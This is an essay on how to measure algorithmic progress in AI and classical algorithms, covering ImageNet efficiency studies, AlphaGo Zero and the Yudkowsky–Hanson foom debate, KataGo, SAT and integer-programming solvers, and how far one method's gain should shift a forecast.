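The same formula can be used to calculate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another, but the answer depends on the order in which the factors change. Suppose a hypothetical old model is 60% accurate. Better algorithms alone would raise this to 70%, more compute alone to 68%, and both together to 85%. Algorithms therefore add 10 percentage points if they come first and 17 if they come second. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders (two here, six with three factors), which gives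 13.5 points for algorithms and 11.5 for compute.

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most in the early years, when networks improved greatly on the same training images. Compute and data mattered more later. Epoch AI summarizes the overall split as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The data share is the least certain, because more than half of the models used the same training set. Most algorithmic progress made better use of compute rather than data.

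The Shapley shares count only the compute that went into each finished model, not the compute used in experiments, so they cannot show that nearly half of the progress would have happened without any growth in compute. In *revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the study, one commenter argues that algorithms would keep improving during a pause on large training runs, because researchers test new ideas in many small runs. Another replies that the decomposition is not a causal model, because researchers find better algorithms by using compute for experiments. They agree that experiments take compute but disagree about whether the experiments have to be large, which the Shapley shares cannot show either. A member of the research team says this is unclear, and expects large experiments to matter to some extent.

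### Easy and hard thresholds

Erdil and Besiroglu's main objection to the 44-fold figure is that it depends on the threshold. An invented example shows why. Let the error of an old and a new method fall with compute c as follows:

old: 10% + 40% / √c

new: 5% + 30% / √c

Reaching 30% error takes 4 units of compute with the old method and 1.44 with the new one, a gain of 2.8 times. Reaching 12% takes 400 units with the old method and 18 with the new one, a gain of 22 times. The old method can never reach 9%, so the gain at that threshold is infinite. Algorithms appear less important at an easy threshold because extra compute can make up for an old algorithm. Extra compute helps the old method very little at a hard threshold, so nearly all of the improvement appears to come from algorithms.

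The example also shows the difference between two definitions of algorithmic progress that people often confuse, as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. The first is how much less compute new methods need to match old results, which is what Hernandez and Brown measured. The second is how much more compute old methods would need to match new results. This can be far larger, but is hard to test because the old method may need an impractical amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that estimates for language models also depend strongly on the reference point.

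Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to reach 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months. The halving time is 6.7 months at 80% accuracy, 5.4 at 84% and only 0.7 at 88%. From these estimates, they claim that the choice of threshold can change the rate about tenfold. The rate differs little between 60% and 80%, and nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the step from 84% to 88%. That last threshold is just above the roughly 87% that they cite for recent top models trained without extra data.

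### Why the two studies differ

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month estimate is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, so the studies may not disagree. Erdil and Besiroglu still give two reasons why their central estimate is shorter, but neither is fully convincing.

Erdil and Besiroglu point to the low threshold, since AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is only about 63%. But their own estimate for 60% accuracy is 7.7 months, half of what Hernandez and Brown found near the same level. They also suggest that Hernandez and Brown, who tested old networks with modern software, could have missed progress from software such as NVIDIA's cuDNN library, which makes chips run neural networks faster. Hernandez and Brown left this progress out by design, because they counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly had to estimate compute too, often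 by counting operations, so it is unclear how much of this progress their own figure includes.

Differences in the data probably explain more. Hernandez and Brown's version of AlexNet started training from better initial weights than the original, as far as they knew, which made the baseline stronger and the gain smaller. They also stopped training each network when it reached AlexNet's accuracy, although the network's developers had tuned it for the end of training. Erdil and Besiroglu used models as first published, at their final accuracy, so their estimate includes gains from methods that help only with a lot of compute. Those gains wouldn't show up at AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks designed by architecture search, but that matters little here, because without EfficientNet, Hernandez and Brown's series ends in 2018 with a 25-fold gain and almost the same doubling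 time.

Using published models can itself bias the estimate, because their developers chose how much compute and data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyzes this problem in a similar study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). If developers with unusually good algorithms also use more data, some of the gains from the algorithms are attributed to the data, and the estimated rate is too low. If good algorithms allow them to use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions against taking the exact size of these errors seriously, but the problem applies to almost any estimate from published models, including Erdil and Besiroglu's.

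Hernandez and Brown avoided most of this bias by training the networks themselves under similar settings. Their measurement is more reliable than Erdil and Besiroglu's but narrower, since it covers only the compute needed to repeat an old result. Erdil and Besiroglu come closer to measuring progress in the field of computer vision, and their wide interval, from a 1.4-fold to an 8-fold gain per year, realistically reflects the limits of the data.

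### ImageNet since 2019

OpenAI promised to track efficiency records publicly and invited other researchers to submit theirs. A June 2025 copy of the list still ends with EfficientNet in May 2019, and nobody seems to have extended the 44-fold series since. The organizers of the ImageNet contest had already ended its classification track in 2017, when the winning error was below 2.5%.

Researchers still use ImageNet to test efficiency, but they ask narrower questions. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, fixes the network and measures the time needed to reach a set accuracy. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) lists targets of 22.6% error for ResNet-50 and 22.7% for a Vision Transformer. Since entrants cannot change the network, the test excludes sparsity, residual connections and architecture search, three of the five changes behind the 44-fold gain. The benchmark's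 time limit for ResNet-50 fell from 63,008 seconds in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) to 49,918 in 2026, but this is a rule change, not a measured speedup.

In the discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's study, a member of the team called ImageNet "just a bad benchmark" for computer vision. The team used it because better tests were too new to have results for older models. Researchers can improve their ImageNet scores in ways that do not carry over to other images, and some of this improvement is counted as algorithmic progress in the statistical model. They can also try an idea on ImageNet and see the result immediately, which is rarely possible for broader goals. For both reasons, the team member expected slower progress towards general AI and advised against basing timelines on a point estimate of about one doubling per year.

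## Go in 2017: a dispute over what one program's leap shows

Many research groups contributed to the seven years of progress on ImageNet, but in the board game Go, a single company advanced much more suddenly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Go programs had stalled below professional strength before 2016. By October 2017, DeepMind had a program that was stronger than any human player and had never studied a human game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, took this as evidence that AI in general could advance very fast, while the economist Robin Hanson thought it was almost no evidence for that.

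### Four versions in two years

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rated four versions of DeepMind's program on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength from game results. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Each version had five seconds per move.

| Version | Result it is known for | Chips used in play | Training time | Elo |
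|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | – | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | several months | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | – | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 40 days | 5,185 |

A smaller AlphaGo Zero, which trained for only three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It had overtaken AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours.

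Most of the leap came before AlphaGo Zero, the program known for learning without human games. AlphaGo Master gained 1,119 of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted Go features. Only the last 327 points came with the switch to learning from scratch, and differences in network size or training time may account for some of them.

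The four TPUs in the table are only what the program needed to play, and don't include the hardware used to train it. In three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves and each four-TPU machine plays one game at a time, that takes about 1,500 machines. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which is undated, estimates that the computing needed to repeat the paper's experiments would cost around $35 million. Part of the leap may therefore reflect heavy spending on training.

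### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee each had two networks. A policy network, first trained to imitate human experts, proposed moves, and a value network estimated who would win. A tree search used both to look ahead. It also relied on rollouts, which are fast games played from a given position to the end to see who wins.

AlphaGo Zero has one network for both jobs. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and a value v, its estimate of the result. The search then runs 1,600 simulations. At each position in the tree, a simulation follows the move with the highest

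Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and c sets how much the search explores. The search therefore starts with high-probability moves and shifts towards those that turn out well. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's value for that position instead of a rollout.

The main innovation was to use the search as the training target:

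1. The program plays a game against itself, with a full search before every move.
2. For each position, the computer records π, the share of visits that each move received. When the game ends, it also records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, where p is the network's probability for each move, plus a small penalty on large weights.
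4. The improved network guides the next searches, which produce better targets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A and ends up visiting A 300 times and B 1,200 times. The network then learns to give B 75% and A 19% in that position, regardless of who wins the game.

In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains why this works so well. If two equally strong programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 because of a single better move, training on the winner's moves would provide one useful lesson among some 30,000 moves. A search, by contrast, gives a better answer for every move in every game.

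Silver and colleagues also tested how much the network's design mattered by training four networks on the same games. Adding residual connections, which DeepMind took from image recognition, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Together, these changes added about as much Elo as separates AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master.

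### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing for years about whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the earlier exchange. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on special-purpose components from many companies, and much less on architecture.

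Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that Go had turned out the other way. People had built up knowledge of the game over centuries, and DeepMind made a stronger program without using any of it. DeepMind did this alone with a simple design, rather than buying parts from a market of specialists. Go programs went from being unable to challenge a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years. Yudkowsky's original case for foom relied on AI systems that improve themselves, but AlphaGo Zero didn't redesign its own algorithm. He concluded that large, fast gains do not require such self-improvement.

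This argument is strongest where it points to a failed prediction. If accumulated expertise protects a field from sudden advances, Go should have been well protected. The Go example also partly answers the worry that people notice only the methods that happen to improve suddenly, because researchers had regarded Go as a grand challenge long before DeepMind solved it.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice against itself. He expected the reply that the real world contains facts much harder to learn. In that case, he wrote, Hanson's side should state this assumption explicitly and watch for evidence against it.

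### Hanson's reply

In a reply the same month, Hanson said the debate had always been about how fast one system could grow relative to everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy, rather than about single tasks. AI had often made rapid progress in narrow domains, but he thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

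He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a new and impressive general tool, but computer science already had many such tools. Sorting algorithms and linear regression, for example, are simple, apply to many fields and far outperform people, yet they had not brought general AI close. Most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. Architecture can therefore matter a great deal within one simple tool but little in a system made of many. So finding one more tool is weak evidence about whether a handful of tools will ever be enough for general AI.

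Hanson's point is hard to answer from Go alone, because both sides expected occasional successes of this kind. He agreed that neither view could easily be proven wrong, and said the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turn out to be. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, lumpy innovations could change his view of intelligence, and he suggests job automation as a possible measure of overall progress.

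### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Other groups soon rebuilt DeepMind's program, which weakens Yudkowsky's point about one laboratory pulling ahead. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) recounts that Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat professional players after two weeks of training on 2,000 GPUs, and that volunteers donated computing time to train Leela Zero. The Chinese company Tencent built another version, PhoenixGo.

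KataGo was the most efficient of the early reproductions. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. This took 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo, making KataGo about 50 times more efficient. It was about 10 times more efficient than Leela Zero.

To find the sources of the gain, Wu removed one technique at a time in training runs of about two days and estimated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each one.

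| Technique | Saving in training | Specific to Go |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search on a quarter of moves, shallow search on the rest | 1.37× | no |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the target | 1.25× | no |
| Global pooling, which gives the network's layers a summary of the whole board | 1.60× | no |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30× | no |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65× | yes |
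| Extra Go features as inputs, and two endgame shortcuts | 1.55× | yes |

The first technique, which mixes shallow and deep searches, shows how such savings arise. Each game yields only one result, so the network needs many games to learn to judge positions, and shallow searches make those games faster to play. But it needs deep searches to learn to choose moves, because a shallow search rarely departs from what the network would have played anyway. KataGo uses shallow searches to play many games and trains only on the positions it searched deeply.

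The factors for the four general techniques multiply to 3.6 and those for the two Go-specific ones to 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. Wu suspects that this is too low because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

Both sides can find support in these figures. Most of the measured gain comes from simple changes that might work outside Go, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the gain took many modest improvements, and knowledge of Go still helped two years after AlphaGo Zero had discarded it. Hanson's picture of progress through accumulated detail therefore fits KataGo better than it fits AlphaGo Zero. Still, Wu estimates that a program without the Go-specific techniques would reach the same strength with about 2.6 times as much training.

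A fiftyfold gain between AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 and KataGo's 19-day run in June 2019 would mean that efficiency doubled every 3.5 months. However, the baseline is Facebook's reproduction rather than DeepMind's own program, and some of the gain came from fixing mistakes. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, says that KataGo's second run took little more than three days to overtake the first, which had lasted a week. The second run used slightly less hardware and differed mostly in bug fixes and minor optimizations.

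*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 29 times as much as the 2019 run.

Individual improvements since then have been about as large as earlier ones. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that replaying games from positions where the search nearly chose another move improved sample efficiency by 47% on the full-size board. One of KataGo's techniques contributed a similar gain, so this result does not show that progress has slowed. Multiplying efficiency by 50 again would take about ten independent gains of this size.

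Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what cost DeepMind millions, partly because language models write the code. In *AutoGo*, his description of the project, he reports that his best model wins 77% of its games against the latest stable KataGo. If the cost fell from $35 million to $5,000 between October 2017 and May 2026, it halved about every 8 months. This figure is very rough because the two amounts cover different experiments and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

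### Self-play beyond Go

Yudkowsky's view gained support within two months, when DeepMind applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 of 100 against the shogi program Elmo. It also beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40, and needed about an eighth of the compute to match it. In 2020 DeepMind's MuZero extended the method to Atari video games by learning its own model of each game instead of being given the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists an open-source version for Hex, Othello and Havannah.

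Efficiency gains carried over between games less reliably than the basic method did. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a strong chess program from random play in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. He drew on KataGo's ideas but warned that their usefulness depends on the game, because the best split of compute between playing more games and searching more deeply may differ. He considered tuning his system on small Go boards but decided the results were unlikely to transfer to chess.

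Outside games, the results are mixed. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. DeepMind made a breakthrough in protein folding, but its AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures measured in laboratories, not from self-play. *Analysing KataGo* (2025) says that researchers have applied search methods inspired by AlphaZero to many problems beyond games, and mentions interest in using them for autonomous driving.

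Jang gives two reasons why AlphaGo's tree search has not yet worked well for language models. First, the formula above depends on how often the search has tried each move. A Go board offers at most 361 points to play on, but a language model can continue a line of thought in so many ways that the search would almost never try the same one twice. Second, the value of a half-finished argument is much harder to estimate than that of a half-finished game. Developers instead let the model complete an answer, check it, and reinforce everything that led to a correct one. Jang considers this a far less efficient way to learn, although he does not rule out a return of tree search.

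This evidence favors Hanson's view of AlphaGo Zero itself, that it was a powerful tool for problems that have exact rules and a clear result and are easy to simulate. DeepMind's programs for the video game StarCraft and OpenAI's for Dota 2 kept self-play but had to replace the tree search, because they could not easily simulate future play.

### One architecture for many tasks

The larger dispute was whether broad ability needs many specialized parts. Later events mostly supported Yudkowsky. The Transformer began as a translation system, and a single model of that design can now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer scientific questions. Hanson's account would have suggested a complicated combination of separate tools. His estimate of centuries also looks much too long, because the same models have improved on many kinds of tasks at once over several years.

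Three other features of language models fit Hanson's position better. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so the broadest systems, unlike AlphaGo Zero, are built on accumulated human knowledge. Their developers also combine many improvements in data, training and software. And no company has pulled far ahead of the rest. On Epoch AI's software-engineering scale, for example, the leading Anthropic model was only slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Such close competition is unexpected on Yudkowsky's account of a single runaway system, although it does not rule out such a system later.

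### A possible leap and an average rate

Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly answering different questions. One example is enough to prove that a leap is possible, and AlphaGo Zero did so for a difficult, well-defined game. The average rate of progress also depends on all the tasks in which nothing dramatic happened.

Suppose an economy has 50 equally important tasks, each with its own method. In one year, AI becomes 1,000 times better at one of them and 10% better at the other 49. The geometric average, the 50th root of the product of the 50 factors, is a gain of only 26%. Hanson could therefore accept every fact about AlphaGo Zero and still be right that average progress was slow.

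The calculation changes if the tasks share a method, because improving that method can then improve performance on all of them. Go programs in 2017 did not yet share a method with other tasks in this way. Even AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, and making one network stronger did not improve the others. A general-purpose language model comes much closer to using one method for many tasks, so rapid progress in training such models is better evidence about the average rate of progress than equally rapid progress in Go.

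## Classical algorithms: how much rates differ from one problem to another

Efficiency gains within a single method are a good guide to a field's progress only if the field's methods improve at similar rates. Some of the best evidence on this comes from classical algorithms, exact procedures for tasks such as sorting a list, factoring a number or planning a schedule. Records for several of these tasks go back decades, and a few researchers have compared rates of improvement across many tasks. They found that the rates differ enormously, even between closely related problems.

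### Six domains in 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected the records of algorithmic progress she could find, in order to learn how fast AI might improve once intelligence depends on software.

| Domain | Data | Gain from all causes, unless noted | Algorithms compared with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (SAT) | solver competitions, 2007 to 2011 | 5–15% a year, on nearly constant hardware | – |
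| Chess and Go | rating lists, tournaments and game servers | 50 Elo a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | about equal |
| Factoring | record factorizations since the 1970s | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | mainly one report that argued for more simulation | exponential growth in effective speed | about equal |
| Operations research | integer programming solvers, 1991 to 2007 | speed doubled every year, on constant hardware | – |
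| Machine learning | tests of speech, translation, parsing and vision | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | – |

Overall, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. This range is weak evidence of a common rate across domains, because it leaves out those where she could not separate the two causes, and she calls her chess estimates very noisy.

In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests that algorithms might keep pace with hardware because better hardware lets researchers try more ideas for algorithms, and there may always be plenty of decent ones to try. A shared cause like this would make one method's progress more informative about the others.

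Individual rates still varied widely. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Grace found that such solvers needed about 10% less time each year, so their speed doubled every six and a half years. Integer programming solvers also search through combinations of choices, but their speed doubled every year.

Grace's machine learning examples include parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence. Their accuracy rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93% by 2008. She warned that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by another, and the rise from 90% to 93% removed almost a third of the remaining errors. AI Impacts adds that by 2017 observers generally saw faster progress in machine learning than her report describes.

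### 113 families of algorithms

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council's data came only from linear solvers, which may not be typical. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, where the algorithms in each family solve the same problem.

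They count an improvement only if it lowers the rate at which the worst-case number of operations grows with the input size, n. The gain is the old number of operations divided by the new one, so it depends on n.

The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ operations on a list of n numbers. Researchers soon reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 to n. The total gain is a factor of a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million.

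Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even for large inputs. Some may already have had the best possible algorithm, while others may have received little attention or remained intractable. Another 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The computation needed to solve these problems had often grown exponentially with n, until someone found an algorithm that made it grow only as a power of n.

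| Size of the problem (n) | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Because the rates are so uneven, their mean and median differ widely. At a problem size of one million, the median family improved by 15% a year, but the arithmetic mean must be at least 140%, because 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median could also have been close to zero in a slightly different sample, since nearly half of the families barely improved.

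The survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, so it excludes most of machine learning. It also leaves out constant factors, such as the difference between n and 4n operations. Leaving them out seems to matter little, because Sherry and Thompson found nearly the same gains in the 65% of families for which they could reconstruct fuller operation counts.

### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

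Counting operations doesn't measure how a program performs on an actual computer. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, each on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
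|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, best single one | 73 | 93 |
| Old solvers, at least one of the three | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, best single one | 106 | 195 |
| New solvers, at least one of the three | 124 | 198 |

Twenty years of better software and twenty years of better hardware had the same effect on the combined results of the three solvers in each group. Either change alone raised the number of problems solved from 87 to 124. Both together raised it to 198, so each change added 37 problems if it came first and 74 if it came second. Individually, the new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one.

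Individual programs were far from this even split. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSAT, which won a 2019 competition, went from 77 to 195. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that tuning for modern hardware played a part. They also caution that other solvers or problems might give different results.

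These counts can't be converted into a speedup, because a solver that misses the time limit by one second gets the same score as one that would have needed a century.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints, such as the cheapest set of shipments that fills every order. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the values to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder.

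*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period. On problems that both generations could solve, linear solvers had become about 9 times faster and integer solvers about 50 times faster on the same computer, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. The doubling times are 6.3 years for linear solvers, 3.5 years for integer solvers and 4.6 years for hardware. Even within this one field, software outpaced hardware on integer problems but not on linear ones.

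Gains also vary within integer programming. In a selection of problems that Koch and colleagues ran with old solvers on an old computer and new solvers on a new one, the total speedup ranged from 33-fold to nearly 44,000-fold. An integer solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and then, if necessary, splits the problem into many smaller ones. For the problem with the largest speedup, the old solver worked through 28,354 smaller problems, while the new one did not need to split it at all.

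The factor of 50 excludes every problem that the old solvers could not finish within a day. In the newest test set, that was 149 of 240 problems, which the new solvers solved in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Counting each failure as the full time allowed would make the speedup depend on the time limit. On this set, the speedup is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Koch and colleagues therefore report the newly solvable problems separately from the speedup.

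Time limits may also explain a large disagreement about CPLEX, a commercial solver. One earlier study that Koch and colleagues cite found the 2007 version 68 times faster than the 1991 version, or a doubling every 32 months. The records behind Grace's yearly doubling cover the same two versions, and at that rate the speedup over 16 years would be about 65,000 times. But the 1991 version solved only 15% of the test problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, so a direct comparison leaves out most of the time it would have needed to solve them all. Grace's records instead give the speedup from each version to the next, so fewer of the comparisons involve such a weak solver.

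The source of those records may also contribute to the gap. Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed the benchmark and analyzed the results, and had an incentive to show large gains.

Other published figures are just as far apart. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from 1991 to 2015, or a doubling every 15 months, excluding hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware. Koch and colleagues' average of about 1,000 is at the bottom of that range.

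### Smooth averages and sudden steps

Grace describes progress in her domains as mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years, while Sherry and Thompson describe "large, but infrequent" improvements. Both can be right, because averaging over many problems smooths out the jumps in each one. Hernandez and Brown cite this averaging as part of the reason the record for linear programming looks so steady.

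Koch and colleagues describe a problem's typical history. First, a better algorithm makes an unsolvable problem solvable. Then software and hardware both speed up the solution until the problem counts as easy, and after that most gains come from hardware. For example, no solver could handle one very large linear program when researchers published it in 2008. CPLEX solved it in 139 days in 2009, and modern solvers on a bigger computer need 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speedup. The earlier step from unsolvable to solvable has no finite speedup.

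A SAT problem in Grace's report shows how such a history affects a measured rate. The best solver took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. Speed doubled every 1.7 months in the first two years and every 17 months in the next five. It is unclear what hardware was used, but the large early speedup coincides with Grasp, a solver that avoided repeating combinations of choices that had already failed. Another problem from the same collection, c6288, was unsolved in every test from 1994 to 2008.

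Rates measured over short periods can mislead, even when averaged over many problems. Grace compared 189 SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions. The time needed to solve them fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, which gives doubling times of 58 and 19 months. The 2011 competition used a somewhat newer processor, but Grace thinks this probably explains only part of the difference.

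Similar jumps occurred in other fields. Gurobi reports that a single release of CPLEX in 1998 made integer programming more than ten times faster, largely by implementing 30 years of unused theory. In chess, nearly all of the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, after decades of steady gains. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades when Grace wrote, and her data showed no sign of the jump that came with AlphaGo two years later.

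In Sherry and Thompson's data, an algorithm that takes n³ operations has a 1.55% chance each year of being replaced by one that takes n². For a problem of size one million, that step cuts the number of operations by a factor of a million. Spread evenly over time, such steps amount to a gain of about 24% a year. But someone who watches one algorithm for one year will almost certainly see no gain, so a single year reveals little about the long-run rate.

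### What one method's gain says about the average

When one method makes a very large gain, how far a forecaster should revise an estimate of the field's average depends on how certain the forecaster already is about that average and how widely methods vary around it. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not measurements.

Gains multiply, so it is easier to work with their logarithms to base 10. Suppose a forecaster believes that the average method improves 2.5 times a year, which is 0.4 on this scale, and that this belief has a standard deviation of 0.2. Individual methods vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.6. If both distributions are normal, the new estimate after one method gains x is

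new estimate = 0.4 + w × (log₁₀ x − 0.4), where w = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.1

The weight w is the share of the surprise that the forecaster should attribute to the field rather than the method. A thousandfold gain is 3 on the logarithmic scale, so the new estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.66, or a gain of about 4.6 times a year. The forecaster's uncertainty about the average barely falls, from 0.20 to 0.19.

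| Uncertainty about the average | Spread between methods | Weight w | New estimate after a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 4.6 times a year |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 31% | 16 times a year |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 4% | 3.2 times a year |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3% | 3.0 times a year |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 31% | 16 times a year |

The update is large only if the forecaster knows little about the average or has reason to think that methods improve at similar rates. The exact size of the gain matters less. With the original inputs, a gain of 72,000 (the highest figure for WaveNet) would raise the estimate to 7.0, and a gain of 34 (WaveNet's approximate saving in arithmetic) would raise it to 3.3.

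Sherry and Thompson's results suggest that a spread of 0.6 is too small, at least for classical algorithms. A normal distribution with a median improvement of 15% a year and 14% of families above 1,000% has a standard deviation of about 0.9. With that spread, the new estimate is 3.3 times a year. This is a rough guide, because the actual distribution has two clusters and describes averages over decades. The spread in single years would probably be wider.

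The thousandfold gain is evidence against the original inputs. It is four standard deviations above the expected gain under those inputs, which puts the chance of a gain at least that large at about 1 in 50,000. A forecaster who sees one should suspect that methods vary more than expected, which is a reason to give any single method less weight.

Observing more methods helps. With the original inputs, the average gain across nine independent methods counts as much as the forecaster's prior belief, provided the forecaster picked the methods without knowing their results.

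### When a method attracts attention because it was fast

If a method came to attention because it was the fastest of 100, the other 99 gained less, so its gain should raise the estimate by less than if the method had been picked in advance. The size of the difference depends on how widely methods vary. If their standard deviation is 1.0, the fastest of 100 will typically improve about 800-fold in an ordinary year. A thousandfold gain is then close to what the forecaster should expect, and it raises the estimate only from 2.5 to 2.7, compared with 3.2 for a method picked in advance. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the fastest of 100 typically improves only about 80-fold. A thousandfold gain is then so extreme, even for the fastest method, that learning how the method was selected hardly changes the estimate of 4.6.

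A forecaster rarely knows how many methods a striking example was chosen from. Several examples in Grace's sources were probably selected because they showed fast progress. Integer programming drew attention after its solvers had already become much faster. Most of her physics data come from a report written to win support for large simulations. The SAT problem that became 16,000 times faster to solve in two years comes from a collection that a researcher chose to illustrate fast progress.

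Grace recommends relying more on competitions than on retrospective surveys, and on problems that researchers singled out before progress began. This makes a large difference for SAT, where the time needed to solve the competition problems fell by only 19% a year. At that rate, a 16,000-fold gain would have taken about 45 years.

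## Language models: what an estimated 22,000-fold gain consists of

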